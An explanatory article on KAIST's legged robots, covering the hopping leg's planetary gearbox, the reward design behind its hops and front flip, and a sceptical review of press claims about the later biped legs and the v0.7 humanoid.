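The team chose these numbers by integer optimization, the same kind of whole-number search it had used for HOUND's gears. For the gears to fit together, the fixed ring needed as many teeth as the sun plus twice the larger planet set (44 + 88 = 132), and the output ring needed as many as the sun and both planet sets combined (44 + 44 + 32 = 120). The planets also had to mesh at equal spacing around the sun, which these tooth counts allow with four planets but not with three.

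Among the designs that met the conditions, the search looked for the lowest value of a formula that favoured a large sun gear, small planet gears, a small output ring, and a fixed ring that filled the space inside the rotor. The chosen fixed ring measures 79.2 millimetres across at the line where its teeth mesh, and the rotor's inner diameter is 79.4 millimetres. Because the gearbox sits inside the motor, the knee actuator is only 47.2 millimetres thick, about seven millimetres more than the ankle's.

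The minimum gear sizes mattered as much as the scoring formula. A sun gear with 12 teeth, planets with 60 and 16, and rings with 132 and 88 would also give exactly 20:1. This combination scores about 11,600 on the published formula, where lower is better, compared with 17,360 for the chosen design. Without other limits, it would have ranked higher in the search. But its sun gear would be only 7.2 millimetres across, too small for the 12-millimetre cable hole.

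The laboratory had used this type of gearbox before. In 2022 it presented an actuator that could switch between gear ratios of 6.91 and 44.93 by locking different parts of the gearbox, according to KAIST.

Friction is a likely drawback. The output ring's slow movement is the difference between two faster ones, so the teeth mesh many times for every turn of the knee. The published specifications do not include the gearbox's efficiency. When Kang and colleagues trained the robot to flip, they varied the simulated knee friction between zero and 0.7 newton-metres. That is very small compared with the peak torque of 320 newton-metres, so they evidently expected the joint to turn freely.

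### What the policy senses and estimates

The hopping policy turns readings of the robot's own body into target joint positions. It also receives the operator's speed command and a repeating clock signal that sets the rhythm of the hops.

The second network, called the estimator, works out the body's speed, whether the foot is touching the ground, and the height of the ground around the foot. While the foot is planted, the body's speed can largely be calculated from the speed of the joints and the rotation of the body. This doesn't work in the air, so the network has to rely on recent history.

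The estimator also supplies the ankle's angle and speed. The robot measures the positions of the two ankle motors, but converting them into the foot's angle takes some geometry because both motors move the foot through the linkage. The true values are available in the simulator, so the estimator can train against them while the policy learns to move.

The linkage also complicates the simulation. Robot simulators usually represent a body as a branching chain, in which each part attaches to the one before, but the ankle's rods form a closed loop. The team had the simulator pin the loose ends together. Each attempt starts from a random pose, so the ends may not meet at first. The simulator holds the ankle in place and pulls the rods into position before the attempt begins.

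Training again used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Kim and colleagues published enough detail about their own training of HOUND to check Park's figure of a year of practice in four hours. They ran 400 simulated robots for four seconds at a time and repeated this 10,000 times:

$$400 \times 4 \text{ s} \times 10{,}000 = 16{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 185 \text{ days}$$

This took five hours on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. Half a year in five hours is slower than Park's figure, but of the same order if his "year" is the total for all the copies. The other reading, 400 years in four hours, would be far faster, which is another reason to think he meant the total.

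### Rewards that keep the robot within a range

The team wanted the robot to hop without overextending its knee, spinning its joints too fast or dragging its foot. Designers can subtract points for each fault, but they have to find the right size for each penalty by trial and error. A penalty that is too small has no effect on the policy, and one that is too large may make standing still the best choice.

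Choe and colleagues used barrier rewards instead, which Kim and colleagues had developed on HOUND. The designers give each quantity an allowed range, and the score drops steeply as the quantity approaches or passes the edge. If $z$ is the distance inside a limit, the score for that limit is

$$B(z) = \begin{cases} \ln z & \text{if } z > \delta \\ \ln \delta + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(2 - \frac{z}{\delta}\right)^2 & \text{if } z \le \delta \end{cases}$$

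The formula applies separately to the lower and upper limits, and the two results are added. The number $\delta$ sets the point where the penalty changes smoothly from a logarithm to a quadratic curve. A smaller $\delta$ makes the penalty outside the range steeper.

The hopping robot's knee can bend to 130 degrees, but its allowed range in training was about 6 to 120 degrees, with $\delta$ equal to 0.08 radians. Before weighting, the scores are as follows:

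| Knee angle | Score with a plain logarithm | Score with the barrier formula |
|---|---|---|
| 63° (middle of the range) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 115° | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 120° (upper limit) | minus infinity | −3.3 |
| 125° | undefined | −6.1 |

A plain logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit, which an untrained robot will often reach. The barrier formula still gives a finite score there, and the score improves as the knee moves back toward the allowed range, so the algorithm can learn from the mistake.

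The same method sets the rhythm of the hops. Kim and colleagues defined a clock, $g(t) = \sin(2\pi t/T)$, where $T$ is the length of one cycle, and a quantity $f$ that equals $g$ when the foot is on the ground and $-g$ when it is in the air. Requiring $f$ to be at least zero would force the foot to spend exactly the first half of each cycle on the ground and the second half in the air. For the hopping robot, Choe and colleagues lowered the limit to −0.3, which lets the foot stay down for about 40 to 60 percent of the cycle without a severe penalty. The robot can therefore adjust the timing of a hop while keeping the rhythm.

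They set the barrier range so that the hopping robot could miss its commanded speed by up to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.4 for HOUND, because staying upright mattered more than accuracy. The ordinary speed reward was still higher when the robot matched the command closely.

If penalties are steep, a policy that loses points for every moment outside the allowed ranges may learn to fall quickly and end the attempt. Kim and colleagues therefore used two critics, one to predict the ordinary reward, which includes a penalty for falling, and one to predict the barrier reward. The algorithm puts the results from both on the same scale before adding them, so a very large barrier penalty can't outweigh everything else.

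In simulation, HOUND learned to walk in fewer rounds of training with barrier rewards than without them, on four legs and on two. The difference was larger when it had to climb high steps. With policies trained without barrier rewards, the robot got worse as training continued and eventually stood still. But these policies also lacked the clock that times the steps and the explicit rule for how high to lift the feet, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the barrier formula itself.

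The method does not seem to need very careful tuning, since halving or doubling $\delta$ made no noticeable difference to how well HOUND followed speed commands across 2,000 simulated environments. With the finished policies and no cameras, the real HOUND climbed a 58-centimetre obstacle and HOUND 2 climbed a 67-centimetre one, each succeeding in all five attempts.

### Tests with the real leg

The real robot hopped forwards and backwards repeatedly, following joystick commands of 0.8 metres per second in each direction. Choe and colleagues did not report its actual speed. With the same policy, the robot hopped onto a platform about 85 millimetres high, roughly half the height of an ordinary stair. It had no camera, so it could detect the platform only by landing on it.

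In another test, a person pushed the standing robot with a foot. The robot hopped and recovered its balance. The policy was trained to keep the robot still when the speed command is close to zero. It lost points during training if the robot's centre of mass moved more than four centimetres forwards or backwards from the middle of the foot, or two centimetres sideways.

An umbilical cable connected the robot to its battery and computer, because there was no room for them at the top of the leg. The cable carried only power and commands, and the robot had no external support. This setup was practical for testing motors, but it didn't show whether an onboard battery and computer could survive repeated landings. Choe and colleagues describe successful examples of hopping, stepping and recovering from a push but give no success rates, so the tests show that the hardware can do these things but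 not how reliably.

The hardest test was a front flip, in which the robot turned a full circle in the air and landed upright on its foot. The knee actuator reached its limits of both torque and speed, presumably at different moments, since a motor cannot produce full torque at full speed. A heavier robot would therefore need stronger actuators, or more joints to share the load, to do the same flip.

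### Finding a reward that produces a flip

The flip needed its own policy. The training used no recordings of people or animals, according to the trade website Inspenet, so the reward had to define a flip well enough for the algorithm to learn one. In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

The obvious choice was to reward fast rotation of the thigh, but this produced the useless knee-bending mentioned earlier. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the calf turned the opposite way, so their angular momentum almost cancelled and the robot as a whole hardly rotated.

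They then rewarded the angular momentum of the whole robot, which parts turning in opposite directions cannot fake. This time the robot jumped and began to turn, but it didn't get all the way around because it kept its leg extended. Angular momentum, $L$, is the product of the rotation rate, $\omega$, and the moment of inertia, $I$, which measures how far the mass is spread from the centre. Once the robot is in the air, its angular momentum stays nearly constant, so

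$$\omega = \frac{L}{I}$$

Folding the knee reduces $I$ and speeds up the rotation, but it does not change $L$. The policy therefore gained nothing from folding.

The successful reward used $\omega$ itself, which Kang and colleagues call the centroidal angular velocity. It is the rate at which the robot would turn if all its joints locked at that moment and its angular momentum stayed the same. The robot can increase it by pushing off with more angular momentum or by tucking in its leg, and the policy learned to do both.

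| Quantity rewarded | Highest angular momentum (kg·m²/s) | Highest whole-body rotation rate (rad/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate of the thigh | Close to zero | Close to zero | No take-off |
| Angular momentum | 4.3 | 4.8 | Jump with an incomplete turn |
| Centroidal angular velocity | 6.0 | 10.6 | Full flip |

In the successful flip, the robot straightened its knee, pushed off through its heel and left the ground rotating at 7.4 radians per second. It then folded the knee, which cut its moment of inertia by about 30 percent and raised the rotation rate by 43 percent, to 10.6 radians per second. A full turn takes about 0.6 seconds at that rate, compared with 1.3 seconds at 4.8 radians per second, which would be far too slow for a jump of this size.

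Training can produce a poor solution even when the reward measures the right thing. The policy rewarded for angular momentum ended up with less of it than the policy rewarded for rotation rate. If momentum were all that counted, it could have scored better by copying the other policy's take-off. The other reward terms may have discouraged this, or training may have converged on a mediocre jump.

The full reward divides the two-second manoeuvre into take-off, flight and landing:

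$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{take-off, 0 to 0.5 s} \\ \text{forward rotation rate, kept between } -0.1 \text{ and } 10 & \text{flight, 0.5 to 1.05 s} \\ -0.5 \times \min(|L|,\ 2.5) & \text{landing, 1.05 to 2 s} \end{cases}$$

The policy gets no reward for rotation during take-off, so it must learn which push leads to a good flight. The reward for rotation stops increasing at 10 radians per second, and the trained robot's rotation peaked only slightly above that. During landing, any remaining angular momentum reduces the reward, because a robot still turning when it lands will probably fall over.

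Kang and colleagues multiply this reward by three, add one, and multiply by the sum of ordinary terms such as those for smooth commands and moderate torque. A rotation rate of 10 therefore makes the ordinary terms worth 31 times as much. Because the two parts are multiplied, smoothness still matters when the robot spins quickly.

Training within the motor operating region, which had helped HOUND run faster, proved necessary for the flip. A policy trained without it completed the flip in a simulator with fixed torque limits, but landed too early when the researchers added the motor's real limits to the simulator. It lacked the torque to build angular momentum at take-off and to fold the knee quickly in flight. The policy trained within the real limits also worked on the physical leg, where the measured torques followed its commands.

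### The broken gear

An earlier version of the flip policy had the right reward and realistic motor limits, and it completed a flip on the real leg. On the second attempt, the landing fractured the sun gear in one of the ankle actuators.

That policy already had a penalty for hitting the ground hard, but it did not protect the gear because the force on the foot is a poor guide to the load on each actuator. The ankle's linkage can send more of an impact to one motor than the other, depending on where and at what angle the foot touches the ground. A gentler landing on the wrong part of the foot can strain a gear more than a harder landing elsewhere.

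Kang and colleagues added a penalty on the load itself. At each simulation step, they used the geometry of the leg to convert the impact force on the foot into a torque on each joint. They averaged the size of these torques over the time between the policy's commands and applied a barrier reward with a limit of 30 newton-metres.

Even a steep penalty might not be enough, because an impact lasts only a few hundredths of a second and a policy could still score well over the rest of the two seconds. The researchers therefore gave the simulator a 50 percent chance of ending the attempt whenever the load passed a critical level, much as a broken gear would end it on a real robot. They didn't end every such attempt because a policy lands badly most of the time early in training, and it would have had little practice at what comes after a landing.

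The new policy learned to land on one corner of the foot and roll onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The old policy put the foot down flat, so a small error in angle could make it skid or twist unpredictably. In simulation, the average load was similar for both, but the new policy's peak loads were lower and varied less between landings.

On the real robot, the estimated peak load on the sun gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres and came later in the landing. These figures come from the joint's motion, since the robot had no sensor to measure the load directly. They are slightly puzzling, because the ankle motor can put 22 newton-metres through the same gear. Either the gear had very little strength to spare, or the estimate missed the sharpest part of the impact.

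The robot then completed eight flips without breaking anything. After a failure on the second attempt, that is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if both policies had been equally likely to break a gear, a single break in ten landings would have had a 20% chance of happening in the first policy's two. The lower measured peak and the change in landing technique are better evidence that the penalty helped.

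Kang and colleagues tested only front flips, on one robot. The biped can split a landing between two feet, but it is about six times as heavy as the one-legged robot, so gear loads remain a concern. Choe and colleagues were already designing the biped around the hopping robot's electronics and gearbox method. KAIST announced the finished legs in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily.

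## September 2025: a pair of legs runs and moonwalks on a treadmill

KAIST announced the finished legs on 19 September 2025. The robot had two legs, hips and a waist, but no arms or head. According to The Asia Business Daily, the team designed and built all the core components itself, including the motors, the reducers (gearboxes) and the motor drivers (the circuits that regulate the current). KAIST said the robot had a top speed of 3.25 metres per second on flat ground and could handle height differences of more than 30 centimetres.

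The announcement also credited the team with developing its own reinforcement learning algorithm. But for the one-legged robot, the laboratory used PPO, a common algorithm, and its own contributions were mainly the rewards and the realistic motor limits. The same is probably true of the legs.

The published height and weight, 165 centimetres and 75 kilograms, probably describe the complete humanoid rather than the legs alone. They are the measurements of the man whose proportions Choe and colleagues used for the design. The single leg they built was 84 centimetres long, so two such legs with a waist on top would be far shorter than 165 centimetres. If the figures are for the complete humanoid, the machine in the video was lighter than 75 kilograms.

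Two conference papers accompanied the announcement, and both are about the one-legged robot. JongHun Choe's paper, for the Humanoids 2025 conference, described the hopping leg and its gearbox. The other, for the Conference on Robot Learning, described the front flips. The Asia Business Daily makes it sound as if Choe's paper covered the pair of legs, because it names Choe as first author of "this research" and says the team would present the results at Humanoids 2025.

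KAIST's publication list still has no paper on the full legs, and none of its four titles from 2026 mentions a humanoid. The *News & Updates* page of KAIST's Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory has only one item about the humanoid, an appearance on the television channel YTN Science. The evidence for what the legs can do is therefore a video, KAIST's statement and a later interview, none of which gives success rates or describes the training.

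### The tests in the video

The video lasts two minutes and two seconds, according to Newsflare's *Scientists create robot that can perform Michael Jackson's 'moonwalk'*. It opens with the moonwalk on a conveyor platform, as tech360.tv's *KAIST Humanoid Robot Showcases Advanced Mobility, Moonwalk* describes it. A human dancer does this by standing on the toes of one foot while the other foot slides backwards, flat on the floor. Which foot slides depends on how the weight is shared. If the sliding foot carries a share $s$ of the weight $W$, and both soles have the same coefficient of friction $\mu$, the standing foot can hold its place only if

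$$\mu s W \le \mu (1-s) W, \quad \text{so} \quad s \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In a moonwalk, the foot with less weight on it slides, so the dancer has to keep shifting weight smoothly from one foot to the other. This is unusual for a walking robot, because the reward used to train walking or hopping usually penalises a slipping foot. KAIST has not explained how it trained the movement. A moving belt can also carry a planted foot backwards, so it is hard to tell how much of the glide came from the robot without knowing the belt's speed.

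Next, the legs walk at 0.98 metres per second, according to 112.ua's *KAIST presents a robot that runs and dances the moonwalk*. This is about 70 percent of an ordinary human pace. The legs then run at 2.6 and 3.3 metres per second, according to UNN's *KAIST humanoid robot recreates Jackson's moonwalk and runs at 12 km/h. Video*.

The faster speed is beyond the reach of an ordinary walk. A walking body passes over its straight supporting leg in an arc, and only gravity keeps it on that arc. If $L$ is the length of the leg and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the highest possible speed is

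$$v = \sqrt{gL} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 0.84} \approx 2.9 \text{ m/s}$$

This uses the hopping robot's leg length because KAIST has not published the biped's. People switch to running at about 2 metres per second, well below their own limit.

tech360.tv's still from the run at 3.3 metres per second shows the robot on a treadmill "supported by cables", according to its caption. The site's account doesn't mention cables in the other tests. It isn't clear from the caption whether the cables were slack or tight. Slack cables would have no effect unless the robot fell, but tight ones would carry some of its weight and steady its body, making the run easier.

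In other respects, a treadmill is a reasonable place to measure speed. At a constant speed, the forces on the legs are much the same as on a fixed floor, and the belt gives a more reliable reading than the robot's own sensors. But the surface is flat and uniform, and the robot doesn't have to turn. HOUND was about 9 percent slower on an athletics track than on a treadmill.

In the push test, people kicked and shoved the legs, which recovered and went on walking. The reports do not say how hard the pushes were. A simple model of balance gives an idea of what recovery involves. If a push adds a speed $\Delta v$ to a robot whose centre of mass is at height $h$, the point of support has to move in the direction of the push by about

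$$d = \Delta v \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

for the robot to come to rest. With the centre of mass 90 centimetres up, a push that adds 0.2 metres per second requires a shift of six centimetres. A robot standing on a 20-centimetre foot can manage this by pressing down with its toes. A push that adds 0.5 requires 15 centimetres, which is beyond the end of the foot, so the robot has to take a step. The policy does not need to contain this formula, but it has to put the foot in roughly the right place, and quickly.

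The duck walk is slower but hard on the knees. Newsflare took it for the rock-and-roll stage move, though tech360.tv's description, walking forward with deeply bent knees, sounds more like the squatting exercise. Suppose the thigh and calf are each 42 centimetres long and the hip is directly above the ankle. When the knee bends by an angle $\theta$ from straight, the torque needed to support a weight $W$ on that leg is

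$$\tau = W \times 0.42 \times \sin\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

A straight knee needs almost no torque. With its knees bent to 100 degrees, a 75-kilogram robot needs about 237 newton-metres, roughly three quarters of the peak torque of the hopping leg's knee. The legs alone would need less because they are lighter, and leaning forward would shift some of the load to the hip. The video also shows straight-leg bounds, an athletics drill driven mostly by the hips and ankles.

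### How fast the legs ran

The press has given four different top speeds, three of which are probably the same result.

| Published speed | Metres per second | Kilometres per hour | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m/s | 3.25 | 11.7 | KAIST's announcement, in The Asia Business Daily |
| 3.3 m/s | 3.3 | 11.9 | Label in the video, in tech360.tv |
| 12 km/h | 3.33 | 12.0 | KAIST's announcement, in The Asia Business Daily |
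| 12.6 km/h | 3.5 | 12.6 | Interview with Park, in Popular Science |

The speed of 3.25 metres per second rounds to 3.3, and its equivalent, 11.7 kilometres per hour, rounds to 12. tech360.tv's figure of 11.88 is the rounded 3.3 multiplied by 3.6, so its extra digits add no precision.

Popular Science reported a speed of 12.6 kilometres per hour in 2026. That is exactly 3.5 metres per second, nearly 8 percent above the announced 3.25. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, so the higher figure may come from a later and faster run. Popular Science doesn't describe such a test, so 3.25 is better supported. At that speed, the legs would cover 100 metres in about 31 seconds, not counting the start.

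HOUND had already run faster on its hind legs, at 3.6 metres per second. It also climbed stairs and carried a 7.5-kilogram object in that posture, all without cameras, according to the KAIST Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory.

### Crossing steps without seeing them

The new legs had no cameras either. In what KAIST called blind walking tests, they crossed scattered debris and went up and down steps. The reports don't give the height of these steps, so the claim of more than 30 centimetres rests on KAIST's statement. Newsflare writes that the robot can "step over" obstacles of this height, which is a different task from climbing onto them. The Asia Business Daily says the figure indicates how well the robot can climb over steps, stairs or obstacles, which could cover both.

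KAIST has not published the controller for these tests, but the laboratory's earlier robots suggest how it could work. The simplest way to avoid tripping is to lift the feet high at every step. This wastes some effort on flat ground, but it lets the robot clear many obstacles without detecting them.

If the foot hits the front of a step, the policy can detect from its recent history that the joint is lagging behind its command. The simulated robot hits many such steps in training. The policy learns to pull the foot back and lift it higher, because this earns more reward than pushing on, which tends to end in a fall.

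Once a foot is on the step, the robot can work out the step's height. It can use its joint angles and the tilt of its body to calculate the vertical distance from its hips to each sole. If the hips are level and these distances are 84 and 67 centimetres, one foot is 17 centimetres higher than the other, about the height of an ordinary stair. An estimator network like the hopping robot's can learn this relationship from examples. In 2022, the KAIST RAI Lab, mechanical engineer Jemin Hwangbo's group, published a method for training a policy and an estimator together.

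The flip policy's history covered only 0.18 seconds, less than one walking step, but the robot does not need a longer memory to climb stairs. On a staircase, one foot is higher than the other, so the policy can detect from the robot's posture that it is climbing and lift the next foot high enough for another stair of the same size.

The method has worked well on four-legged robots. Hyun Myung's group at KAIST developed DreamWaQ, a controller that climbs stairs without cameras or touch sensors, according to KAIST's *Professor Myung Hyun's research team ranks first, surpassing MIT and CMU*. It can also serve as a backup for robots with cameras. KAIST Breakthroughs' *DreamSTEP* (2023) reports that a robot using DreamWaQ kept moving over rough ground without visual data.

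But no amount of training can let a blind policy anticipate a hole. Suppose two corridors are identical except that one ends in a deep drop. Until a foot goes over the edge, the joint and body readings are the same in both, so the policy gives the same commands. If it would walk to the end of the safe corridor, it will also walk into the drop in the other.

The robot may survive a small drop, because the supporting leg can bend while the other foot reaches down. But if it has already moved its weight forward, a fall of 30 centimetres takes only a quarter of a second and ends at about 2.4 metres per second. A robot could test each foothold before putting weight on it, but this would be slow, and a running robot can't do it because both its feet leave the ground. Walls and low beams are also a problem, because the body may hit them before the feet do.

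Speed makes even ordinary steps harder. If each foot spends half its time on the ground, it has to average twice the body's speed while it is in the air. If the policy runs 100 times a second, as HOUND's did, a foot in the air moves about two centimetres between commands when the robot walks at 0.98 metres per second. In a run at 3.3 metres per second, with each foot down for a third of the time, it moves about five centimetres. At that speed, the foot hits an unseen step much harder, and the robot has less time to move it elsewhere. The video's running speeds and its blind walking are therefore separate achievements, and the reports do not describe the legs running over obstacles.

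Myung's group later added vision to its controller, which lets a robot detect a drop before reaching it. A four-legged robot running the new version, DreamWaQ++, stops at an uncertain drop to inspect the ground before going on, according to KAIST's *Professor Hyun Myung's research team develops DreamWaQ++*.

### What the team planned next

In September 2025, the team set three targets for the legs: a speed of 4.0 metres per second, steps of more than 40 centimetres, and climbing a ladder. The speed target is 23 percent above the announced 3.25 metres per second. At the same stride length, the joints would have to move 23 percent faster, and the motors may produce less torque at those speeds.

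Climbing the higher step depends partly on how far the knee can bend. With the same 42-centimetre segments, a robot standing upright has to bend its knee by about 100 degrees to place a foot on a 30-centimetre step directly below its hip. A 40-centimetre step requires 117 degrees, and lifting a 75-kilogram body from that position on one leg takes about 263 newton-metres of knee torque. The hopping robot's knee could bend to 130 degrees and produce 320 newton-metres, so a similar knee could do it with little to spare, and a push from the lower foot would help.

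A ladder requires arms and hands, and the robot has to find the rungs. Park's laboratory was working with four other teams on these parts of the complete humanoid:

- Hwangbo's team at KAIST was developing the arms.
- Sangbae Kim's team at MIT, Park's former colleagues on the Cheetah, was developing the hands.
- Myung's team was responsible for localization and navigation, which means working out where the robot is and how to reach its destination.
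- Jaehwan Lim's team at KAIST was working on using vision to handle objects.

The Asia Business Daily lists a Professor Jaechul Kim alongside Lim, but this looks like a misreading of the name of Lim's department, which Inspenet's *Next-generation humanoid robot developed for extreme environments* calls the Kim Jaechul School of AI. Inspenet also lists South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy among the project's funders. The planned jobs were industrial, such as carrying heavy objects, turning valves and cranks, opening doors and pushing carts. Many of these require the robot to walk and use its hands at the same time, so the leg controller would have to handle loads and forces that were absent in the video.

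## March and April 2026: the whole robot on a soccer field

The complete humanoid appeared on video about six months after the legs. Tech Edition had reported on the footage by 25 March 2026, and James-Rodil's widely read account for Fox News followed on 5 April. The video was probably public shortly before either report, because the weekly video column of IEEE Spectrum (2026) seems to have included it in an edition headed by a tennis-playing robot. That edition probably dates from Friday 20 March, since the website ScatterAI (2026) cited it on 22 March and the next one came out on 27 March.

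The laboratory has published very little alongside the video. On its robots page, KAIST describes a full-size humanoid for dynamic locomotion with fully custom actuators, but gives no specifications or test results. On its news page, it gives HOUND's time and average speed over 100 metres but nothing comparable for v0.7, so most of the detail comes from press accounts.

There is no good evidence that v0.7 came out of the programme on collaborative intelligence to which Tech Edition links it, which another KAIST professor, Young Jae Jang, leads. The same article places the robot's creation in Park's Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory, and James-Rodil names Park as the team's leader. Park's CV also lists him as director of KAIST's Humanoid Robot Research Center since February 2020. Jang does not appear on the laboratory's news page or among the partners that The Asia Business Daily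 listed for the complete humanoid. The confusion may come from the phrase "Physical AI", which both press accounts use. It is a broad label for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, and Jang may well lead a programme under it.

### What each movement demands

Tech Edition describes walking, jogging, jumping, a kick toward the goal and a moonwalk. James-Rodil adds a sprint and a change of direction. Neither gives a speed, distance or height for any of these movements, so worked examples are needed to show how hard they are. The examples assume a 75-kilogram robot with human proportions and, for calculations involving the knee, the hopping robot's actuator.

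A sprint begins with a lean. If the feet push the body forward while it stands upright, it tips over backwards. To accelerate steadily at a rate $a$, the robot has to lean forward by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}$$

At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot would lean forward about 12 degrees. It would need 1.6 seconds and 2.6 metres to reach 3.25 metres per second, and would then have to straighten up to avoid falling forward.

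Once the robot is running, its legs tend to twist the body about the vertical axis, because one swings forward on the left while the other swings back on the right. If each leg has mass $m$, its centre of mass is a distance $d$ from the body's midline, and it moves at speed $v$ relative to the body, the pair has an angular momentum of

$$L = 2mdv$$

Two 12-kilogram legs, each 10 centimetres from the midline and swinging in opposite directions at 1.5 metres per second, have an angular momentum of 3.6 kilogram-square-metres per second. Arms are much lighter but hang further out, so two four-kilogram arms, 25 centimetres from the midline and swinging opposite to the legs at the same speed, have 3.0, which cancels most of it. The legs that ran on the treadmill in 2025 had no arms, so the waist and the foot on the ground had to counter the twist.

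To change direction, the robot also has to lean, this time sideways. On a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$, the lean angle satisfies $\tan\theta = v^2/(rg)$. A robot running at 3.25 metres per second around a three-metre curve has to lean by 20 degrees, and the coefficient of friction between sole and ground has to be at least 0.36. At half that speed, five degrees is enough. The robot also has to prepare the turn a step ahead. To go left, it puts a foot down to the right of its centre of mass, so that the ground pushes it left. James-Rodil writes that v0.7 changed direction "without hesitation", but a sharp turn at a run is much harder than a gentle one at a jog.

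The jump is mostly a matter of torque and joint speed. Suppose the robot crouches, pushes its body up through a distance $d$, and then rises a further height $h$ after leaving the ground. The work done by the legs has to equal the weight times the whole rise, so the average push is

$$F = W\left(1 + \frac{h}{d}\right)$$

To jump 10 centimetres from a 20-centimetre crouch, the robot has to push with 1.5 times its weight, or about 550 newtons per leg. At the bottom of the crouch, with the knees bent to about 80 degrees, each knee needs roughly 150 newton-metres of torque, less than half the hopping robot's peak.

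A knee like the hopping robot's has more than enough torque for a 10-centimetre jump, but the jump takes it close to its speed limit. The body has to leave the ground at 1.4 metres per second, and a knee raises the hip less and less per degree as it straightens. The hopping robot's knee can turn at no more than 10 radians per second, so it can't keep up once it has straightened to a bend of about 39 degrees, and the ankles have to finish the push. The same trade-off between torque and speed decided the gear ratios.

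The moonwalk again depends on which foot slides. The legs had done it on a conveyor platform, but neither press account names the surface for the 2026 version, and James-Rodil mentions it separately from the movements on the field. If v0.7 did it on turf, the task was harder in one respect, because grip varies from place to place. With a coefficient of friction $\mu_1$ under the sliding foot and $\mu_2$ under the standing foot, the sliding foot can carry at most this share of the weight:

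$$s \le \frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1 + \mu_2}$$

If both feet have equal grip, the sliding foot can carry up to half of the robot's weight. If that foot crosses a patch with twice the grip, the limit drops to a third, and a robot that has not shifted enough weight by then will stick or drag its standing foot. The smoothness that online viewers admired can fairly be judged from a video, and it is the only claim about v0.7 that can be checked without timing the robot.

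*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lists three difficulties in kicking: swinging the leg quickly, staying stable on one foot, and coping with noisy sensor readings and outside disturbances such as opponents. The swing disturbs the robot much more than the ball does. A foot moving at 6 metres per second might send a 430-gram ball off at 8 metres per second, giving it a momentum of 3.4 kilogram-metres per second. A straight 12-kilogram leg whose foot moves at 6 metres per second has a momentum of about 29. If the leg gains that momentum in a fifth of a second and the rest of the body stays still, the supporting foot has to push on the ground with an average force of 145 newtons. Stopping the leg then disturbs the robot in the opposite direction while it is still on one foot.

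### The speed came from the year before

James-Rodil writes that the robot can run at up to about 7.3 miles per hour. KAIST had announced the same speed for the legs in September 2025, and the other specifications in the article also match that announcement. The speed may therefore not have been measured in the field test that the article describes.

| James-Rodil, April 2026 | In metric units | KAIST's announcement of the legs, September 2025 |
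|---|---|---|
| Up to about 7.3 mph | 3.26 m/s | 3.25 m/s |
| About 5 ft 5 in tall | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| 165 lb | 75 kg | 75 kg |
| Steps taller than a foot | More than 30.5 cm | More than 30 cm |

The height and weight would match anyway if they describe the complete robot's design, as seems likely. But the legs reached the stated speed on flat ground without an upper body, and neither article indicates that v0.7 ran as fast on the field. It may have been slower, since it had more mass to carry, or faster, since the team had six months to improve it. Tech Edition calls the movement jogging and James-Rodil calls it sprinting, which suggests that neither had a figure for the speed.

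Many of a soccer field's markings have standard sizes, which makes it easy to measure speed there. The penalty area of a full-size field is 16.5 metres deep, and a robot moving at 3.25 metres per second would cover that distance in 5.1 seconds. Anyone could work out the robot's average speed to within a few percent from an uncut side view of it crossing the lines at both ends of the area. Neither article includes such an estimate.

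### What the field adds to the treadmill

The video is evidence of progress even without a reported speed. In 2025, the legs ran on a treadmill with cables attached, according to tech360.tv. On a field, the robot has to start, steer and stop by itself, and small sideways errors in each step add up and take it off course.

The ground is also less predictable. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the surface was natural grass or artificial turf, but both sink unevenly under a foot. If the turf sinks one centimetre more under the toes than under the heel of a 20-centimetre foot, the foot tips forward by 2.9 degrees. If the robot held its joints rigid, a centre of mass 90 centimetres up would move forward by 4.5 centimetres, almost half the distance from the middle of the foot to the toes. The policy has to correct for a different tilt at every step. Soft ground does, however, lower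 the peak force of a landing.

Adding the upper body raised the robot's centre of mass and increased the torque at every landing. The head, arms and trunk make up about two thirds of a person's mass, but the robot's increase was proportionally smaller because the 2025 legs already included hips and a waist. The upper body also gave v0.7 arms it can swing to counter the twist of its legs.

The robot probably also carried its own battery and computer. The hopping leg relied on a cable for power and computing, but a cable would be impractical for a robot running across a soccer field. KAIST hasn't confirmed this, and no one has reported how long the battery lasts.

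In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* included a KAIST video labeled "KAIST Humanoid v0.5", which showed a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Version 0.7 was on the field by the following March. The six months between the videos don't show how long the upper body took to build, because KAIST's partners were already working on the arms and hands when KAIST announced the legs.

### "Over and over"

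James-Rodil's main claim is that the robot is reliable. The article says the real advance is doing the movements "over and over without missing a beat", and describes them as repeatable outside the laboratory. Neither James-Rodil nor Tech Edition says how many times the robot attempted the movements or fell, and KAIST has published no such figures. The claim therefore seems to rest on how the footage looks.

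Footage is poor evidence of reliability because the people who film a robot choose which attempts to show. If a movement works once in five attempts, a team that films ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good take:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Editing matters more when a robot performs several movements. Suppose the sprint, turn, jump, moonwalk and kick each work 80 percent of the time. A single take of all five would succeed only about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If the team films them separately and joins the clips, it needs only one good take of each, and the result can look just as fluent. The press accounts give neither the length of the v0.7 video nor the number of cuts, so it isn't clear whether the video shows a single take or several joined together.

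None of this means that KAIST's humanoid falls often. The laboratory did count HOUND's 100-metre runs outdoors, and all nine succeeded. A robot with a true success rate below about 72 percent would succeed in all nine runs less than one time in twenty. To show by the same standard that a humanoid succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, a team would need 59 successes in a row, which would take perhaps a day or two on a soccer field.

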